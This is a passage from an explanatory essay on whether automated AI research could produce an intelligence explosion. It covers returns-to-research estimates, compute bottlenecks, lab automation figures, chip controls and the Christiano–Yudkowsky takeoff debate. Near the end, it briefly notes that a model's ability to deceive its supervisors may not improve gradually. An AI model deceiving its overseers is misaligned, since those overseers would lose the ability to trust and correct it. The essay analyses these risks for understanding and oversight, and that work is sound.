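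Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which measured how quickly the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems fell, and measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. The same approach gave central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These fields are less like current AI research than image recognition is, and their values vary enough that applying any one of them to language models would be risky.

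The raw numbers also need adjusting. They leave out improvements that let AI do new things rather than do old things more efficiently, which suggests that the true r is higher. They also come from a period when researchers had growing compute for experiments, which suggests that r is lower when compute is fixed. Davidson and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson, after allowing for the limits on experiments, considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r. Davidson and colleagues thought it about 50 percent likely that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress.

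In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how far that acceleration would go. They put the chance that more than three years of progress would be compressed into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance for more than ten years at about 20 percent. They call these percentages guesses, and they are judgements informed by a model. Their r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

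*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds language models to the comparison. Its central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9 across language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Only the 90 percent interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and barely so. The widest interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the unique people who published papers in each field. They call for experiments because they consider the data and assumptions behind the whole debate shaky.

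| Source | What improved | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch's analysis | Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

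The central values are all above 1, which favours acceleration. But several come from the same fields and similar methods, so they are not fully independent, and averaging them would not remove an error common to all of them.

Chan and colleagues list several possible errors in these estimates. Most estimates measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a trained model runs. Compute grew quickly over the same years, so some apparent software progress may have come from hardware, or may have worked only because the hardware was available, which would make the estimate of r too high. Neglecting post-training would make it too low, and counting authors could push it either way, depending on where the researcher draws the boundary of the field. Economists have also tested the underlying equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year,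 far below the rates it has to describe here.

Chan and colleagues also turned Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a timetable. Averaging the central values for the three fields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, about the present rate for training efficiency. After about 17 months, the pace would be more than ten times today's, fast enough to make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. This timetable requires full automation at the start, a constant r, and no other bottlenecks.

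The 17 months depend a good deal on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Growth models normally keep λ at or below 1, because people working in parallel usually get in each other's way. With the same r and the same first doubling, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months if λ = 1 and about 37 months if λ = 0.6. But the process could be faster than projected, because the projection starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of AI researchers. The projected acceleration is therefore more certain than its date, but it still depends on r, and most of the intervals for r include values below 1.

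### Better researchers and more researchers

All of these calculations treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

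Progress eventually stalls if AI improves only in efficiency or only in the range of tasks it can do. If it gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the work that only people can do limits overall progress. Taking on new tasks without getting more efficient spreads a fixed amount of compute over more and more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and task range.

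In this model, progress can accelerate without full automation if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough, even though that share never reaches zero. So Good's condition isn't sufficient, and on Tadepalli's assumptions it isn't necessary either.

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. He combined the horizon's growth with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still had to do. After removing the growth that came from extra compute, he put the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

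To measure efficiency, he relied mainly on other researchers' estimate of the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. They had inferred it from the prices of openly available models. He pooled this with three estimates of training efficiency and divided by the growth in staff at the leading laboratories, which gave 1.07, barely above the threshold. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws, and only the capability condition held in another 37 percent.

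Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. It does fairly reflect how uncertain the published data leave the question. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. None of the draws from the slowest fifth of that rate's range led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of draws from the fastest fifth.

The capability result appears to leave a comfortable margin, but it relies on 96 tasks that METR chose to test models, and their lengths may not match those of tasks in a laboratory. If real research contains more very long tasks than METR's suite does, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less of it. His lower estimates allow for some of this. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need.

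These estimates all consider software alone, with hardware held constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats software as one sector among several. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced singular growth within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. The fourth step is easier to satisfy in this model than with the software loop alone, but the explosion then depends on changes outside the machine, which the classic argument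 does not require.

### How strong the feedback is at present

Estimates of r mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do much of the work. They divide the feedback loop into three links: better models lead to more research, more research leads to better algorithms, and better algorithms lead to better models. They then multiply the strengths of these links. The feedback is strong enough if the product is above 1.

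Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They set the link from research to algorithms at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the link from algorithms to capability from past models, whose scores rose about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). This assumes that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute.

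They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of better models on research, so they calculate how large it would have to be for each point of improvement to lead to another. The threshold is about 15 percent per point. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 percent more productive, algorithms end up about 15 percent more efficient than they would have been, which is enough to raise a model's score by roughly another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching between them made its research 15 percent more productive.

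Their estimate of the actual effect is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another of the company's models, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. In the first section's arithmetic, *k* is a little under 0.6, so each outside improvement leads to total gains a bit more than twice its size before the feedback dies out.

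Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think that even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the effect on research, because labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, during which AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the coding. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the effect over those points would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

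The threshold is no more certain. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A later estimate, which covers the whole process of making a model, including post-training, is tenfold. If research inputs still only tripled, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the present feedback already exceeds. An estimate of 2.5-fold, which covers only the main training of the largest models, would raise it to about 18 percent. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on the same quantity that contributes most to Tadepalli's uncertainty. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

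Chan and colleagues read the same work as evidence that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. That seems a reasonable guess about the direction, but nobody has measured the gap well enough to say when they might reach it.

### What the laboratories report

The most striking evidence of feedback comes from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic reports Claude's share of its merged code, which was still in the low single digits of percent in January 2025. It also reports the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which is more relevant to the argument. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But as Tadepalli notes, the company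 published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them to fit a model.

Neither share measures how much faster research has become. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks people still do limit the overall pace. If AI does 26 percent of the work and people do the rest unaided, research could go at most about 2.2 times as fast as with people alone, even with unlimited AI labour. That figure uses his central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. Across his full range of assumptions, the limit runs from 1.4 to 5.9. If AI did 80 percent of all research, rather than 80 percent of the code, the central limit would be about 60. A company could therefore automate a large and growing part of its research for a long time with only modest gains in speed, then gain much more speed from similar increases in automation.

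Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic says that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This result is more interesting than the line count because many researchers expect judgement about what to try to be the last part of the job that AI takes over, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

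In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thinks this work is valuable, since it uses scarce hardware for it. But the increase also means that research inputs are growing much faster than before. If algorithmic progress doesn't speed up in proportion, the measured returns to research will fall, and so will r.

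Tests with fixed problems give mixed results. In the companies' recent system cards, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given between 8 and 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues model this unevenness. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with the fastest progress in easily checked fields such as mathematics and software.

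A few figures from inside the companies would do more to settle the question than further modelling would. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the rate at which algorithms are improving, the division of research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running models to do research.

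## Can the loop run without more compute, data or people?

Machine learning is largely an experimental science. Researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it, which takes hardware. The fifth step of the argument is that no input of this kind holds the process back. If that is wrong, a laboratory could fill its data centre with AI researchers and still make little progress, because most of them would be waiting for chips.

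### Why research itself needs compute

People use "compute bottleneck" for several different shortages. Too little compute for training limits how capable the next model can be. Too little for running AI researchers limits how much labour the laboratory has. Too little for experiments keeps the laboratory from making good use of that labour, and most of the dispute is about this shortage.

Experiments use a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

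Better software relieves some of these shortages more than others. If a laboratory halves the compute it takes to run a model, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but an experiment that trains a new model may need as much compute as before. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

### How far labour can replace experiments

More labour can save some compute. Careful researchers catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, test ideas on smaller models and choose better ideas. A sceptic will say that these savings run out because some experiments still have to be run. In economic terms, the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input easily replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per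 worker.

With half the weight on each input, the standard formula is:

R = [½ · E^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *R* is effective research effort, *E* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. When σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of *E* times *L*. Holding *E* at 1 and raising *L* shows how much faster research can go when only the labour grows:

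| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how good they are. But a high ceiling can still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose that software efficiency has been tripling every year, that unlimited AI labour arrives all at once, and that λ and β from the previous section are both 1. If the ceiling is 16 times the previous level of research effort, software becomes 16 times as efficient in about ten months, compared with two and a half years at the old rate. After that, progress is slower than before the labour arrived, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort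 can't rise any further. If the ceiling is only twice the previous level, software efficiency doubles in five and a half months instead of seven and a half, which few people would call an explosion.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. At σ = 0.8, it falls from 16 to 5 if compute has two thirds of the weight, and rises to 81 if compute has one third. Nobody has measured the weights for a laboratory with millions of AI researchers.

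A lasting acceleration is harder to achieve than a burst. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, software can accelerate indefinitely on fixed hardware only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

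If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but a greater weight on compute raises the r needed for self-sustaining acceleration. With equal weights, r has to be above 2. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two thirds of the weight, which cuts the effective returns to about a third and puts them below the threshold. So software alone may not sustain acceleration even if compute isn't a hard bottleneck.

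### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee if compute easily replaces labour, and only a little more if it doesn't.

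Their simpler version treats all research compute as interchangeable and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The other version counts near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

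The same purchases support opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices for an experiment. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply while companies bought much more of it. The other uses the price of a training run close to the size of the largest models, which rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they had no substitute for large experiments.

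Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier models. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size gives reliable results, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough in this version, since they improve the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

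Chan and colleagues think the question is open. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve the extrapolation.

The data are also too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training throughout the period. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the estimate that relies on it "could be badly wrong". Epoch's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect either result, but a change in the ratio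 over the decade would distort both.

The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line. At 0.89 with equal weights, research could still become about 300 times as fast, so the practical difference may be small for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later described the findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's paper is useful mainly because it identifies which fact about research the answer depends on.

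### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Epoch had earlier used the σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7, which at equal weights caps research at five or six times its present pace. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He reports that economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which put the cap between about 2 and 100 times the present pace, and argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research.

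Some of his reasons concern the estimates, which come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

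The estimates also measure the effect of more workers but not of better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the estimates omit a gain from better workers.

Davidson's best argument is about experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments can grow even on fixed hardware. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. He replies that the world could run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a serious problem for the version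 of Whitfill and Wu's model in which σ is about 0. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks total experiment compute matters, since that total grew quickly in the same decade and would stop growing in an explosion on fixed hardware.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, given how much unlimited talent could improve experiments and optimise code. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

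Within that range, he says, the bottleneck makes little difference early in an explosion and a large difference later. The formula partly supports him. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the speedups are about 20 and 316 times. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. That threshold is very demanding, and a much smaller explosion could still fit several years of progress into one.

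### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

Even if experiments were free, the improvements they led to might work only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence for this from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). In the main stage of training, algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little.

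A deliberately extreme model shows how limited compute could stall the software loop. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but improving the algorithms stops helping once their quality exceeds the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 1 to 100 makes the system 100 times as capable. Raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing without more compute, so automated researchers could keep making discoveries that their laboratory couldn't use.

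Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because training runs were growing. Companies that expected several times more compute every year had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small run. AI researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for them, and academic laboratories already do some work of this kind.

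This is a reasonable answer, but it means past progress is a poor guide. Past efficiency gains came from a search for methods that work on growing hardware. An explosion on fixed hardware would need a different search, which the leading companies have barely started. This is another reason, besides those in the previous section, to think the estimates of r are too high for software alone.

### Data, judgement and "lossy" self-improvement

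Chan and colleagues consider data as well as compute as a source of friction. They report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by checking models' attempts at problems and training the models on them. AI research is fairly well suited to the same approach, because an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology and many other fields need feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive.

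Data shortages are therefore more likely to produce the narrow acceleration described in the previous section than to prevent an explosion altogether. Even within AI research, better filtering of training text may not bring the same gains again, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help produce growing amounts of post-training material, including practice environments.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the most practical case that people will remain essential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects friction to make the trend look more like a straight line than an exponential, with more loss and repetition as laboratories use more agents.

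He argues in part that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers can make many ideas work together. He says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar hype during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of network designs and settings, and says it never changed his job.

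Lambert's other main argument is that large numbers of agents are hard to use. One researcher can direct three or four productively, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which limits the gain from working in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, adding workers can never make it more than ten times as fast.

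According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR studied a project to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its returns fell much faster than the returns to human labour, and its performance roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. This was one run on one problem, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed. But the result gives some support to Tadepalli's objection to treating many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one.

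The limit on how many tasks a person can assign is a less convincing long-term obstacle, because AI might also learn to assign tasks. Lambert expects models to meet the same difficulty when they manage, but he gives little reason to think they would meet it at the same point. His evidence is strongest for the next few years, while people still supervise the work, and his forecast of a few years of lossy self-improvement mostly concerns that period.

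Chan and colleagues say there are no data showing which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would limit progress. The limit can also rise as research accumulates. In Tadepalli's central case, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling those tasks place on research about 11-fold.

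Good research judgement also reduces the need for compute, because a researcher who can tell which of a hundred ideas will work needs far fewer experiments than one who has to test them all. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. If that ability keeps improving, σ should rise and a shortage of chips should matter less. If it stalls, both the intuition of a few people and the supply of experiments will limit progress, as Lambert expects.

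### When chips become part of the loop

The ceilings above assume a fixed stock of hardware, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. In the formula, doubling the compute for experiments doubles the ceiling, so a limit of 16 times today's pace would become 32 times. As long as companies keep buying chips, a compute bottleneck ties the speed of progress to the growth of hardware but doesn't stop progress.

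AI can also help compute grow, through the chip design and chip production loops from the first section. The design loop, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls the chip technology loop, covers the work that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now. With both loops running, compute is no longer an outside input, because better AI leads to better and more plentiful chips, which lead to better AI.

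A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more hardware to train an even more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can run even if algorithms don't improve at all, and that AI companies already benefit from it, although outside investors still fund most of their spending.

The chip technology loop may be especially strong once it starts. Counting all research inputs, r has recently been about 5 for chips, well above most estimates for software. AI already helps with some chip design, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Money could also run short, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and no economy can support that for long unless AI makes it grow much faster.

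A wider loop of this kind keeps the feedback in Good's argument and could take progress far beyond what software can achieve on fixed hardware. But it depends on chip designers, factories, power supplies, investors and paying customers, so it gives much less support to the idea that a single system could pull ahead on its own.

### What control over chips can do

Because automated AI research depends on compute, outsiders have some influence over it. Local opponents of data centres are already using that influence, in some cases without AI research in mind. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments increase their oversight of data centres used for automated AI research and develop ways to pause particular research workloads. They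 also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

How much outsiders could achieve depends on whether they stop new chips or turn off existing ones. Stopping new chips works best if σ is low, because the laboratory then soon reaches its ceiling. If σ is high, the laboratory can make up for the missing chips with better software and more AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough hardware to run millions of expert-level AI researchers, so stopping new chips might come too late to prevent a large burst of progress.

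Turning off chips reduces research effort whatever σ is. Automated researchers run on the same kind of hardware as their experiments, so halving a laboratory's compute halves both its labour and its experiments, which in the formula halves its research effort. The loss wouldn't necessarily last, since software could still improve on the remaining chips, but it would give people time. Lambert sees a similar control inside the companies, where people decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he doubts that they would hand it all to AI systems for unsupervised research. Competition could weaken that reluctance, especially if AI systems used the compute better than people did.

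Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat compute as largely irrelevant to an intelligence explosion, yet want governments to limit the chips available for AI. These positions are compatible if people need huge amounts of hardware to build the first system capable of redesigning AI, but that system can then find methods that need far less. Limiting chips would make sense as a way to keep people from building the first system, even if the limits would be useless afterwards.

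But that defence depends on AI researchers being able to replace most of their hardware with better ideas, and the evidence doesn't settle whether they can. Collier is right that Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that they can.

The proposed fixed limit on chips would get weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the same number of chips can do 27 times as much after three years. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the chips can do about 3.4 times as much after three years. A strict limit might therefore remain effective for longer than the usual figures for algorithmic progress suggest, if researchers confined to small runs did not get much better at using them.

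## Would the change be gradual?

When people say that AI will improve gradually, they may mean that progress will be continuous, slow or manageable. Progress is continuous if no system is far more capable than the one before it. It is slow if large changes take many years. It is manageable if governments, companies and researchers can understand each change and respond before the next one arrives. The sudden rise that people usually infer from the classic argument would be none of these.

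Evidence that progress is continuous doesn't show that it will be slow. Suppose AI has been improving along a smooth curve, and automated research then makes that progress ten times as fast. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the curve keeps its basic shape, but each year now brings a decade of progress. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would then be regulating systems that are twenty years more advanced, at the old pace, than the ones it first debated. Even slow progress may be unmanageable if the institutions that have to respond to it are slower.

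### Is self-improvement a threshold?

The best-known dispute about whether the change would be gradual is between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander summarised it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" means the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than today's growth. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

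His main argument is that anyone who can build a useful machine could have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Alexander restates this in terms of labour. Suppose a breakthrough in AI research takes some hours of human work and some hours of AI work. As AI gets better, the human hours shrink and eventually reach zero. Just before they do, a breakthrough needs only a thousandth of an hour of human work, so removing it changes very little. On this view, there is no particular day when AI becomes "able to improve itself", and the feedback loop began when programmers first used AI to write code.

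The argument is weaker if all the other work has to wait for the remaining human work. In that case, as the third section explained, most of the acceleration could come near the end, even if the human share declines steadily.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The average number of further splits is called the multiplication factor, and it works like *k* in the first section. At 0.999, one split leads to a total of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky argued that a tiny change in the strength of a continuous feedback process can greatly change how it behaves, so the existence of mediocre self-improvers doesn't mean that great ones are years away. He added that, in evolutionary terms, people took almost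 no time to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI systems.

Yudkowsky is right that 1 is a real threshold for what eventually happens, but near the threshold, no single round brings a sudden change. By the 100th round, the weaker reaction is about 10 percent smaller than it was in the first, and the stronger one is about 10 percent larger. Those 100 rounds take a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb, but they would take 25 years in AI development if each round takes three months. Crossing the threshold is abrupt only if rounds are very short or the feedback quickly rises far above the threshold.

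Alexander also doubted the comparison, because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons escaping or decaying. Any AI that can keep improving itself at all is therefore past the threshold in some sense. He thought it was more useful to ask whether each breakthrough would take more or less time than the last, which is the question r is used to answer in the third section.

### The evidence from chimpanzees

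As explained in the second section, Soares argues from human evolution that the important threshold is general intelligence. Yudkowsky also draws on human evolution, noting that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled both from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step produced mathematics, guns and spaceships.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so some simple changes that would have helped them with both went unused. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products that goes years without a sales department, then sees sales shoot up when it sets one up. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy gains early and get steadier progress. Yudkowsky accepted that people who aim for general ability should get a somewhat different curve from evolution's,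 but he denied that this made steady progress the main thing to expect.

Christiano's reply considerably weakens the analogy, but it also limits his own argument for gradual change. He said that technology tends to change continuously in the respects people are trying to improve, but that other features can change very quickly. Companies measure and optimise how well their models write code, but they have less reason to optimise how well a model can deceive its supervisors. His argument therefore gives less assurance that dangerous abilities like deception will arrive in small steps.

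### Smooth measures and sudden effects

Continuous progress could still have sudden effects. Alexander asks readers to imagine an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can measure its intelligence only vaguely and indirectly. After four years it has reached about 8, and someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. After six years it is at 73, still well below the average person. A year later it is at 219, far above any living scientist, and society is transformed, even though the growth rate never changed. Someone who knew the right scale and where people fell on it could have predicted the date from the start, but everyone else would have seen little happen for six years.

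Language models raised the same problem. When Yudkowsky said that the GPT models had appeared with surprising suddenness, the commenter Matthew Barnett replied that they had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Another commenter, Gwern, answered that nobody could have told from the trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky thought gradualists were citing one smooth trend and then expecting quite different things to be smooth. Christiano offered to predict revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and asked Yudkowsky to name another measure if those were the wrong ones.

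That is a fair challenge, and economic measures are useful because people can check them. But progress is also harder to manage without a good measure. A government can't tell from a forecast that perplexity will reach a certain value in 2027 when AI will be able to design a new weapon.

Mathematics recently provided an example of sudden effects. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that the mathematical advances AI made possible in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He expects machine-learning research to be messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but companies are also investing much more in automating it. The surge in mathematics shows that a field can change within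 weeks once models pass the level it requires. This is compatible with continuous progress in AI, since the models behind the surge may have been only somewhat better than their predecessors.

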